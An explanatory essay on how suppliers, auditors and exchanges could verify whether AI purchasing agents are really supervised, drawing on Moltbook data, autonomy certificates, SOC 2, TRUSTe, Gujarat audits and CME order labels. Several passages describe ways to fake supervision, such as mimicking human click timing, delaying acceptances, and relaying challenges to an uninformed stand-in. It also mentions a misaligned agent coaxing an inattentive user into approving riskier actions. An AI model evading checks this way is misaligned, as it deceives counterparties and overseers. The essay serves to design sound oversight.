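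Instructions given in advance are just as hard to see. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that Moltbook agents follow files in which their owners set out beliefs, personality and posting rules, but the gaps between posts would look the same without such a file.

### Pauses and mouse clicks

A supplier negotiating with the purchasing agent might look at shorter delays. If the agent normally answers in three seconds but takes six minutes over the final price, it may have asked the manager.

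The agent may have paused to consult a manager, but software also pauses for other reasons. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) recorded the web traffic of six AI agents and found long idle periods, which it attributes to the agent waiting, for example for confirmation or for extended reasoning. The study also found that timing depended more on how developers had designed the agent system than on the type of agent, and that it may change with the task or website. To tell waiting for confirmation from extended reasoning, a supplier would therefore need to know how this agent behaves on this kind of deal without a manager, which suppliers rarely know.

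Delays can also change for reasons unrelated to supervision. When Moltbook switched to the 30-minute heartbeat, the median wait for a post's first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to a surge of new posts that exceeded the agents' capacity to comment.

Supplier websites can also measure mouse clicks and movements. According to *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), browser automation produces uniform clicks that last under 10 milliseconds, while human clicks last around 100 to 120 milliseconds and vary much more. Human sessions also produce 10 to 50 mouse movements a second. These features can show whether a person is operating the browser, but not whether anyone is supervising the agent. A manager who approves orders on a phone, for example, never touches the supplier's page. A program can also easily imitate the length of human clicks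 by holding the button down for a random time of about 110 milliseconds.

Detection experts are sceptical of timing for the same reason. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, drew on 14 interviews to rate 12 kinds of public evidence that an AI system is operating outside human control. They gave continuous, faster-than-human activity a low detection value because it is "easily mimicked", meaning that agents can adopt a human pace. They add that detecting careless review requires monitoring how humans respond to the agent, which a supplier can't see.

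### What speed and volume can rule out

A very fast reply can refute a claim of supervision because it would almost never occur if the claim were true. A slow reply can't confirm the claim, because an unsupervised agent can also reply slowly. Confirmation would require behaviour that almost never occurs without supervision. Time stamps in an approval log can likewise refute a claim of supervision but not confirm it.

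Suppose the supplier rewrites a 900-word contract and the agent accepts it four seconds later. Reading it at 240 words a minute takes nearly four minutes, so no human read the new version first. If the agent had said "my manager reads every change first", the supplier would know that was false. Many first comments on Moltbook also arrived too quickly for a person to have read the post. One in ten came within six seconds, while the posts that drew any response averaged 147 words, which would take a person about 37 seconds to read.

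A burst of activity is weaker evidence than a fast reaction that nobody reviewed an agent's actions. A manager might review fifty orders over a week and have the software send them all in the same second on Friday. The agent with a median gap of 0.012 seconds could in principle have been publishing material that someone had already checked. A fast reaction to a new contract leaves little time for review, because nobody can check the contract before the supplier has written it.

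That excuse is less plausible when an agent sustains a high volume of posts, because a reviewer's time is limited. On February 5, four Moltbook accounts, apparently under one person's control, posted about 118,000 comments, or more than one a second all day. No single person could have examined each of them. At lower volumes, whether every post could have been reviewed depends on the number of reviewers. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied Moltbook in late April and early May and found an account that averaged a post every 3.4 minutes for 15 days. They treat such volume as evidence of automation, though they can't verify which accounts are human. One person couldn't have reviewed those posts as they appeared, day and night, but three people working in shifts could have.

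| Observation | Claim it refutes | Claims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent accepts a new 900-word contract in four seconds | A human read this version first | The firm authorised deals like this; a human can still cancel |
| The agent negotiates for 59 hours without a break | One person watched throughout | Several people took turns; one person approved the final terms |
| The agent places 10,000 orders in a day | One person examined every order | A team did; one person set limits or checked a sample |

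The supplier will often lack the numbers for the last row, because it can't see the firm's other orders. A marketplace that hosts the agent could at least count the orders placed there.

A careful firm can also avoid being caught by delaying every acceptance for a few minutes, so the method will mostly catch careless firms and firms whose agents misreport their supervision without anyone planning it.

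### Live challenges

The supplier can test for supervision by asking for something that a supervising human could provide and an unsupervised agent couldn't. For example, it could ask at an unpredictable time for the manager to join a call.

The supplier learns more from a challenge that is harder to fake. Suppose 60% of firms have a manager following the deal, and these managers respond within ten minutes 80% of the time. The supplier first sends a written question for the manager, but an unsupervised agent can write a convincing answer itself, say, 70% of the time. The supplier then tries a challenge that requires the manager's registered phone, and only 10% of unsupervised firms pass.

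| | Written question | Challenge to the manager's phone |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised firms that pass | 48 | 48 |
| Unsupervised firms that pass | 28 | 4 |
| Chance of supervision after a pass | 63% | 92% |
| Chance of supervision after a failure | 50% | 25% |

The written question barely changes the supplier's starting estimate of 60%. The phone challenge is much more informative, mainly because only 10% of unsupervised firms pass it, but firms can raise that share by paying somebody to answer the phone. A failure isn't conclusive, since 12 of the 48 firms that fail have a manager who was at lunch. It is stronger evidence if the agent has just said that its manager is available.

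Moltbook tried the opposite challenge. From February 25, it hid new posts until the poster solved a maths puzzle meant to verify that it was an AI. In the following week, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The forum loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it didn't keep the spam out. A person who wants to pass as an agent can give the puzzle to a language model. Similarly, an agent that needs to pass as supervised can forward the supplier's question to a person who knows nothing about the deal.

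The supplier can make this relay harder by testing what the person knows. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how well an agent hands over to a human, and it separately times how long the human takes to acknowledge the request and how long they take to be in competent control. A manager who answers within thirty seconds and then needs twenty minutes to work out which valves the call is about was reachable but probably wasn't following the negotiation. A hired stand-in would struggle too, unless the agent supplied a good summary, which a capable agent can do in seconds.

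The supplier could also run its own planted-error test by sending a draft for 1,000 valves when the two sides have discussed 100. If the agent accepts the draft and says its manager has checked it, the supplier has good reason to doubt the check, although even a careful manager sometimes misses errors. If someone queries the quantity, the supplier can't tell whether the manager or the agent noticed the error. An honest supplier would have to correct the draft before anyone relied on it, and a customer who found out about the test might reasonably buy valves elsewhere.

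## Can an outside auditor certify supervision?

A supplier that plants a mistake in a draft contract to see whether the buyer's manager catches it may lose the customer. An outside auditor could run the same test with the buyer's permission, examine records that the buyer would never show a supplier, and give every supplier the result. Suppliers would be trusting the auditor rather than the agent, which helps only if the auditor looks carefully and gains nothing from being lenient.

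### A certificate for the agent

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue *autonomy certificates*. A certificate gives the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, on a five-level scale from operator (least autonomous) to observer (most autonomous). It applies to one operating environment and one technical specification, which includes the agent's model, prompts and tools. Developers would store it with the agent's metadata, so a supplier's software could look it up before negotiating.

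To get a certificate, the developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent in a private test environment and an *autonomy case*, which is a written argument that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. It is modelled on the safety cases that engineers write for dangerous systems, and it contains objectives, arguments that the agent meets them, evidence, and the scope within which the case holds. For the purchasing agent, the objective might be that it never places an order without approval. The argument might be that the ordering software rejects any unapproved order, and the evidence might be 10,000 trial orders.

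The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent meets the objectives, the certifier issues the certificate. Otherwise, it asks for a revised agent or a revised case. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifier could be a government agency, a company, or a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

A change to the specification or the environment can invalidate the certificate. For example, if the developer gives the agent a tool for editing the firm's supplier database, the agent may face new decisions that need approval. The developer would then have to submit an updated agent and case, though the certifier could review a minor change faster.

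### Testing how much help an agent needs

Most tests of AI agents count completed tasks, which doesn't measure autonomy if autonomy is a design choice. Feng and colleagues point out that reading an agent's code wouldn't show a certifier how the agent and its user interact. They instead sketch an *assisted evaluation*, in which a standby user, a person or another AI, helps the agent and records what help it needed.

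1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, *T*.
2. The agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches *T*, the tester classes it at the observer level.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at the approver level.
4. The user becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches *T*.
5. The tester reads the user's log and assigns the level that matches the help given.

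Suppose the tasks are 100 purchases and *T* is 90.

| Round | What the standby manager does | Purchases completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 61 |
| 2 | Approves or rejects | 82 |
| 3 | Also gives preferences and advice | 93 |

The tester would class this agent at the consultant level. An agent that needs its user to run everything would take five rounds to classify, so the tester can save time by starting at the level that seems most likely. If the agent passes there, the tester gives it less help in the next round to check that it doesn't belong at a more autonomous level.

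This procedure finds the least help with which an agent succeeds, whereas the certificate is supposed to give the most autonomy with which it can run, and the two can differ widely. The agent in the table got 39 purchases wrong when it worked alone, but it may still have placed those orders. It needs a consultant to do well, and the test doesn't show that it would wait for one. Conversely, an agent that always consults its manager about delivery dates, even though it could succeed without doing so, would pass in the first round and look fully autonomous.

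A supplier cares more about what happens when the manager doesn't answer. The certifier could test this by leaving every request for approval unanswered and counting the orders the agent places anyway. It could also plant text on a product page saying the manager has already approved the purchase. Feng and colleagues offer their procedure as an early idea. The certifier's private tests could include both of these checks.

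### From the product to the firm

Even a perfect test of the agent would not show how closely a firm supervises it. Suppose 500 firms buy a purchasing agent certified for the approver level at most. One firm has an experienced buyer read each order and another has a script click "approve", but both have the same certificate. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at this level. They also ask how to detect a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with its user's) that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

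Read strictly, the certificate would no longer apply once a firm changes the agent's prompts or tools, because both are part of the specification. A firm that installs a purchasing agent will normally make such changes by writing its own instructions and connecting its own payment system. The developer may not know about the changes, and the supplier won't, unless secure hardware identifies the version that is running.

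A high ceiling is also uninformative. An agent certified up to the observer level can run unattended, but a careful firm may still approve everything it does. The supplier learns much only from a low ceiling, which means that the agent should stop and wait for someone or something at certain points, though placing an order may not be one of them.

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a different kind of certification, called Certified Delegation, to settle who decides whether a user's agent may operate the user's account on a platform such as an online marketplace. The platform couldn't refuse a certified agent merely because it is software, but could refuse any other agent. To qualify, an agent would have to meet verifiable requirements such as explicit authorisation that the user can revoke, auditability, limits on request rate, and restraint in collecting data.

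Zhang and Xu model the user, the agent's provider and the platform as parties who invest first and then bargain over the gains. Each party gets its *Shapley value*, the average of what it adds over every sequence in which the three could join. Suppose automated buying is worth $12 per order when all three cooperate. If the platform can block the agent, automated buying requires all three, and each gets $4. If the user has a right to delegate, the user and the provider might make $9 without the platform's cooperation. The platform then adds $3 when it joins last, which happens in one third of the sequences, and nothing otherwise, so it gets $1 and the other two get $5.50 each.

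A larger share gives the user and the provider more reason to invest in the agent. But if every agent had a right of access, providers would spend too little on safety, because the platform and other people bear some of the harm. Certification is meant to reward the investment while keeping unsafe agents out. It does better than both alternatives in Zhang and Xu's simulations, though they describe the values they chose as illustrative, not as estimates of any real dispute.

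Their requirements would give the supplier some useful facts, but an agent could meet all of them even if nobody looked at what it bought. In the example, certification is worth $3 per order to the user and provider together. A scheme that opens markets therefore gives firms a stronger motive to cheat, and the penalties for cheating have to rise with that motive.

Both certificates are still proposals. Companies and engineers were developing other schemes for agents in 2026, which cover authority to pay (AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent), records (the Internet-Drafts on agents' activity) and risk classification (the TrustX framework). None of them certifies that a particular firm's manager has been checking orders, and there seems to be no established scheme that does.

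### What a SOC 2 report covers

Buyers of business software already rely on a certificate of how a company operates, called a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. An independent accountant examines the company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy (Lazzarotti, *The Delve Scandal*). These controls might include rules on who can open customer records and how staff respond to a break-in. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the professional standards for this work.

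The report comes in two forms. In a *Type I* report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company had suitably designed controls in place on a particular date. For the purchasing firm, this could establish that on March 1 the software required a named manager's approval for large orders. In a *Type II* report, the accountant also tests whether those controls worked over a period. This could establish that from March to May the software held the sampled orders until that manager approved them.

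An autonomy certificate is closer to Type I because it concerns how an agent is built, but the supplier needs something closer to Type II. Even that would cover a past period. Topflight Apps, a software company, asks what a customer's controls look like during "the other nine months of the year".

According to Corporate Compliance Insights, SOC 2 has for years been the default signal of trust in business software. Purchasing departments demand the report, sales teams hurry to get one, and once it arrives, everyone tends to give it little further thought. A company can therefore benefit from a report even if the audit behind it was careless.

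### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up that sells software to automate compliance work. Its founders left MIT in 2023 to build it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In March 2026, anonymous former customers of the company Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused it in *Delve* of selling fake compliance. They alleged that it hosted public "trust pages" listing security measures its clients had never put in place. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations that conclusions existed before the observation period had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective although evidence for access reviews, logging or incident response tests was missing.

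The claims rest largely on leaked documents. *The Delve Scandal*, a post on the blog of the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, repeats the allegation that 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports used identical templates. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, all 259 leaked Type II reports recorded no security incidents and no personnel changes, which it considers effectively impossible for a real group of companies.

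Delve denies the accusations, calling them a mix of "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context". It says that every compliance platform uses policy templates. It also says that independent auditors, not Delve, are responsible for the final opinions, and Infinity Compliance quotes its statement that "we have never signed an audit report".

Captain Compliance describes the leaked documents as drafts, so they are weaker evidence than those numbers suggest. If 259 drafts share the same default text, nobody had yet adapted them to each client, but an auditor might have done so before signing. The more damaging allegation is that auditors signed conclusions somebody else had written in advance. To test that, an investigator would have to compare the signed reports with the evidence and the dates the auditors received it.

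No regulator had taken formal action by April 4, according to Analytics Drift. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, quietly dropped the company, but that was a business decision, not a finding. AICPA writes in an undated notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is "looking into" anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. It would act against its members if it found they had broken professional standards, and it helps state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

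The profession has meanwhile changed how accountants check one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* sets out guidance from May 2026, which doesn't mention Delve. It warns reviewers that examining one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If timelines look unreasonable or there are other signs of risk, a reviewer may compare several files, often about five, from different partners at the accounting firm. If the reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client, the work doesn't meet professional standards.

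A supplier could not make this comparison because it sees only one report about one customer, and a copied report can look good until someone compares it with the others. If auditors certify supervision, they should have to submit all their reports to a body that compares them. They should also have to state who collected the evidence. Delve's defence is that the auditors were responsible for the opinions, and a supplier has no protection if the software company and the auditor each assume that the other checked the evidence.

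### Were certified websites safer?

Even a genuine certificate can mislead. In the 2000s, organisations such as TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their sign-up and payment pages. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than those without.

The study covered about half a million popular sites and used safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that had Edelman on its advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

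| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. By Edelman's counts, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when the comparison included only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

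Edelman's explanation is *adverse selection*, meaning that the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to get a seal. TRUSTe made this easy by relying heavily on what applicants reported about themselves, and the sites it certified paid it up to $7,999 a year. It had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. Users had sent it 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and it concluded that none of them required a site to change anything.

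TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims are true, the seal may not be useful, because the certified sites may still be worse than the sites that never applied.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman accepts this, but argues that ordinary users read TRUSTe's seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Suppliers could misread a supervision certificate in the same way. A certifier might check only that a human approves each order, while suppliers assume that the human also reads it.

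The rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau network, had stricter entry rules. Applicants had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better, but the difference could be luck, since three of the 287 failed and the rate among other sites would predict about seven. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that BBBOnLine's did worse, though it was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The stricter vetting was also slow. BBBOnLine reported 631 certificates and a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy seal to new applicants.

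TRUSTe's seal seems to have become less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites on its list in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites listed in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members can give a seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploit before users notice. Similarly, the first few firms to certify their supervision of AI agents may be the careful ones, so good results in the first year would not show whether the scheme works.

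### Changing who pays the auditor

TRUSTe and many SOC 2 auditors depend on fees from the companies they examine. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this dependence can matter and what happens when the payment arrangement changes.

Since 1996, Gujarat's more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired its own auditor and paid around 24,000 rupees (about $480) for the audit. That was less than it typically cost to take the measurements properly, and some auditors were evidently not taking them. This happened even though audit teams had to requalify every two years, no auditor could serve a factory for more than three years running, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

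In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for a random half of 473 factories over two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
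| Rechecks | None that auditors were told to expect | Unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on the rechecks |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of the ordinary factories. For one pollutant, soot and dust from boilers, those factories' auditors had reported 7% of readings above the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it.

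Under the new terms, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Hiring more honest auditors doesn't fully explain the drop, because some audit firms worked under both the old and new terms at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The result was also partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and the estimate fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The evidence that auditors became more truthful is therefore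 stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A higher fee doesn't help if the factory can secretly pay the auditor more, and an auditor who fears rechecks may still be lenient if lenient auditors get hired again. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay, because auditors in the reformed group reported about 0.26 standard deviations more pollution just when it began.

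The analogy with supervision is limited because nobody can go back and measure how closely a manager read an order last Tuesday, whereas a second visitor can measure a chimney again ten days later and expect a roughly similar reading. An auditor of supervision needs to produce other evidence that a colleague can check.

### Designing a supervision audit

For the purchasing firm, an audit that took these cases seriously might work as follows.

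1. *Someone else appoints and pays the auditor.* A marketplace could assign auditors at random and pay them a flat fee from a fund to which all the buying firms contribute.
2. *The auditor samples orders without warning.* It takes them from suppliers' records rather than from the firm's own log, and asks for the matching approvals the same day.
3. *The auditor plants faulty orders among the real ones.*
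4. *A second auditor rechecks a fifth of the work.* It requests the same approval records again and plants faulty orders of its own.
5. *The certificate ends quickly when the facts change.* Suppliers look up its current status in a public register instead of relying on a copy.

Sampling from suppliers' records can turn up orders the firm left out of its activity logs, because a firm can't hide an order from the company that filled it. If 5% of the firm's orders went out without approval, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same-day deadline gives the firm little time to invent an approval record, and almost none if the supplier received a hash of the approval with the order.

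The samples and planted orders must be unannounced, unlike the ordinary audits in Gujarat, whose dates the factories knew in advance.

Two auditors can't observe the same moment of a manager's attention, as they could measure the same chimney, but they can each plant faulty orders, measure how many the manager refuses, and compare their results. The body that runs the scheme could test the auditors in a similar way. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Here, a cooperating firm could let a script approve its orders for a week. If an auditor certified attentive human review for that week, the body would know the certification was false.

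The faster supervision can change, the sooner a certificate should expire. If the manager resigns on a random day and nobody replaces them, a one-year certificate would remain valid for another six months on average, and a one-month certificate for about two weeks. The approval gate could shorten that time further by notifying the register whenever somebody changes the list of approvers or switches the gate off.

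Fast revocation could help a dishonest supplier, who could watch the register for firms whose managers have just stopped checking. The firm could protect itself by having its agent stop placing large orders as soon as the certificate lapses, which would make the unwatched agent much harder to exploit.

The auditor also needs to face consequences for careless certification. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and proposes that regulators make them publish complaints about the sites they certify. For purchasing agents, the certification scheme could publish how often certified and uncertified firms have disputes over mistaken orders. If the certified firms did worse, as TRUSTe's sites did, suppliers would know to ignore the certificate.

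A useful certificate would contain measurements rather than a level or a badge. It might read, "From September to November, an auditor appointed by the marketplace sampled 60 of this firm's orders above $10,000. A named employee had approved all 60 before they went out. The same employee refused 27 of 30 faulty orders planted as a test." A supplier could reasonably conclude that the employee catches most errors of that kind.

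Such an audit would not be cheap. If it cost $6,000 a year, a firm that places 300 large orders a year would pay $20 per order, which is easy to justify on a $40,000 purchase. A firm that places ten would pay $600 per order. If the manager's time costs $300 per order, certifying the supervision would cost that firm twice as much as the supervision itself, and it might do better to offer its suppliers a call with the manager.

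## Do mandatory labels for human and automated action work?

Auditing some firms' supervision would cost more than the supervision itself. A marketplace might therefore prefer a cheaper rule that requires every order to be labeled as placed by a person or by a program. Futures exchanges have had such a rule for more than fifteen years.

CME Group runs four American exchanges for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as silver or Swiss francs, at a set price on a later date. Since June 5, 2011, every order sent to its electronic platform, Globex, has had to carry one of two labels, manual or automated, according to CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). The exchanges added the requirement to their Rule 536.B in October 2012, and it remains in the current rulebook, CME Group's *Chapter 5 Trading Qualifications and Practices*.

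### What counts as manual?

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. An order is automated if it is "generated and/or routed without human intervention".

Suppose a trader enters an order for 500 silver contracts, and the trader's software releases it in batches of 50 over the afternoon. CME requires the automated label because an algorithm sends the orders to the exchange, even though a human chose what to buy and how much. The label describes only the last step before the exchange, so a trade labeled "automated" may still have been a human's decision.

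| What happens | Label |
|---|---|
| A trader types an order that goes straight to the exchange | Manual |
| A trader types an order and an algorithm manages its release | Automated |
| A program decides what to buy and sends the order | Automated |
| A trader types one order and a tool adds a related one | Manual for the first, automated for the second |
| A program drafts an order and a trader clicks to send it | Unclear |

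The last case most resembles a purchasing agent whose manager approves its orders. CME's definition of automated entry includes "any order generated by a computer system", which suggests the automated label. But the trader also submits the order directly, with a mouse. ICE Futures U.S., a rival exchange, uses the same definition of automated entry, but its *Tag 1028 (“Manual Order Indicator”) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes a manual order as generally one submitted by an individual "button pusher", which suggests the manual label. A manager who approves orders without reading them would also fit that description.

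ICE itself labels every order placed through its website or mobile app as manual. This stops traders from choosing the wrong label, but the label is accurate only if a person is using the site or app. If an AI agent operated the page by moving the mouse and clicking, its orders would be labeled manual even though nobody had lied.

### Who checks the label

CME tests a firm's software before the firm can use it for trading. In CME Group's *Manual Order Indicator Tests*, the firm sends sample orders with the appropriate label, manual or automated, and software that handles both kinds of order must send one of each. Passing shows that the software can send the labels it needs, but not that it will send the right one when a real trader is using it.

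When a trader connects directly to the platform under the guarantee of an exchange member, called a *clearing firm*, that firm is also responsible for the label's accuracy. It must act if it knows, or should know, that the trader is getting the label wrong. CME also expects clearing firms to tell their customers about the requirement and verify with them that they are filling in the field correctly. A clearing firm can't see who is at the keyboard, so in practice this may mean asking the customer. A supplier of valves would still want a bank or marketplace in a similar position, with its own reasons to care whether the buyer's label was true.

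The clearing firm must also keep an electronic audit trail for at least five years, or make sure that someone else does. The trail covers every message to and from the exchange, including the label, with timestamps to at least the millisecond. The person entering the order must not be able to change the timestamps.

An investigator can use these records to find some false labels. If an order marked as manual follows a price change by three milliseconds, no human typed it in response. The exchange also has an advantage over a supplier because it sees all of a trader's orders. Automated trading teams are allowed to use their shared IDs only for automated orders, and each manual order must carry the ID of the person who entered it. Manual orders placed under one person's ID day and night for a week would look suspicious, though a program can avoid this by keeping to a human pace.

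CME Group's *Data Investigations* lists "Manual Indicator accuracy" among the items its staff review in annual exams and periodic checks, but doesn't explain how they test it. The federal rules, as published by FindLaw, require exchanges to review random samples of audit-trail data and to test account numbers and customer codes for accuracy, but don't name the manual label.

### What a false label costs

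CME's *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Certification* (2020) lists the label among the fields for which CME staff can impose a *summary fine*, a fine without a full disciplinary case. These fines run from $1,000 to $5,000 per offense for individuals and up to $10,000 for firms. A first offense may bring only a warning letter, though nobody can get two letters for the same offense within twelve months. Staff can refer egregious cases for formal charges, which can carry larger penalties.

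Published cases about the label itself are hard to find. Rule 536.B covers many fields, and the published fines tend to concern other ones. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) announced a $2,000 fine for the firm Archr for submitting incorrect account numbers. BGC Financial and E D & F Man paid the same amount for the same mistake, according to two other notices from that year. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Fine* (2022) describes a $1,000 fine for wrong account numbers and misuse of a holding account.

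In April 2024, ICE fined Deutsche Bank $10,000 under a rule that covers the trader's ID, the account number and the manual label, according to FX News Group's *Deutsche Bank gets a slap on the wrist for ICE Futures rule*. The article doesn't specify which of the three was wrong, so the fine may not have concerned the label.

In the most relevant CME case, Xiaofen Li traded silver futures with an automated system in March and April 2016 while placing manual orders on the opposite side of the market, all under one ID. CME requires separate IDs for automated and manual orders unless the automation is minor. Li settled without admitting or denying the findings, paid $15,000 and accepted a five-day suspension, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017). The notice doesn't mention whether the orders were labeled correctly.

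This record could mean that most labels are accurate, that mistakes end in warning letters, or that the exchanges rarely check. The regulator has doubted some of the exchanges' checks. In a review of two of CME Group's exchanges, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2014), found their programs generally compliant but told them to make their reviews of audit-trail data effective and timely, and to set a "meaningful" minimum fine for audit-trail failures, high enough to deter repeat offenders.

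How much $1,000 matters depends on the trader. A firm that sends 1,000 orders a day sends about 63,000 in a quarter. If it mislabeled all of them and paid the same $2,000 that Archr paid for a quarter's errors in another field, the fine would be about three cents per order.

CME punishes poor supervision under a different rule, and the penalties can be far larger. The company theAlgoLab.com ran an automated trading system for its customers and itself. Between December 2018 and August 2019, the system placed orders to close positions without regard to how much the market could absorb. Twice, these orders set off other traders' automatic orders, and the exchange briefly halted trading in Swiss franc futures and options. A disciplinary panel found that AlgoLab had failed in its duty to supervise because it had not properly either monitored the market or tested the system. AlgoLab neither admitted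 nor denied this and paid $105,000, which also covered other violations, according to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2020).

An "automated" label on those orders would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that the system was badly supervised. AlgoLab had also entered orders under its customers' personal IDs, which made it harder to see who was really trading. Cornerstone Research's *Trends in CME Disciplinary Notices* counts 846 notices from 2018 to 2024, of which 153 cite the duty to supervise. The exchange usually learns about poor supervision when something goes wrong rather than from a field in the order.

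### Who can see it

The label goes to the exchange, and other traders apparently never see it. CME Group's *Market by Order (MBO)* describes the most detailed public feed, which shows each order's size, price and place in the queue under an anonymous number. The description doesn't mention the manual label. CME's rules also forbid it to identify traders when it publishes proprietary data collected for regulatory purposes. Exchange staff, the CFTC and the US Justice Department can see the underlying records.

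A futures trader may not miss the information much, because the exchange's rules already settle some of what a supplier would use it to find out. Traders can immediately accept any bid that hasn't been withdrawn, and the price of a completed trade is binding unless exchange officials cancel it. The seller therefore doesn't have to ask whether a manager at the buying firm might still say no. A marketplace for valves could use a similar rule to give suppliers finality without any label. The rule wouldn't prevent an order for ten times too many valves, but it would establish in advance who pays for the mistake.

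The label's low visibility also helps explain why the exchanges can manage with small fines. A trader can't get a better price by pretending to be a person if the counterparty never sees the label. The more useful a label is to the counterparty, the more tempting it is to fake. Suppose a marketplace showed the label to suppliers, and a firm could gain $450 per deal by falsely claiming human approval. A $10,000 fine would cancel that gain only if the marketplace caught at least 4.5% of the false labels, or a higher share if first offenses drew only a warning.

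### A label that review can remove

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they can skip the disclosure only if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty applies from August 2, 2026.

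The purchasing agent's offers to a supplier fall outside this rule, since nobody publishes them to inform the public. Agents that write for the public are more likely to be affected. Nannini and colleagues list Article 50 among the provisions that agents can trigger by writing social media posts or compiling research reports. They found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents.

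Suppose a local news site has an agent write an article about flood defences. If an editor checks the figures and the publisher takes responsibility, the article can run without a label. If the editor clicks "publish" without reading it, the site should arguably label it, but may call the click a review and omit the label. Readers would then see the same unlabelled page in both cases, as they would if a journalist had written the article.

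A site can therefore benefit from the exemption by claiming to have reviewed an article, whether or not it did. Suppose a site expects a label to cost it €40 in lost readership per article. A careful check costs €25 of an editor's time, and clicking "approve" without one costs €1. By avoiding the label, a careful site gains €15 per article and a careless site gains €39, unless someone can tell them apart.

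Article 50(4) itself doesn't specify how long the review must take or how thorough it must be. If a regulator wanted more than a symbolic review, as the Amsterdam appeal court did from Uber, a record of approval alone would be weak evidence. The editor's corrections would be stronger evidence, although a good draft may need none.

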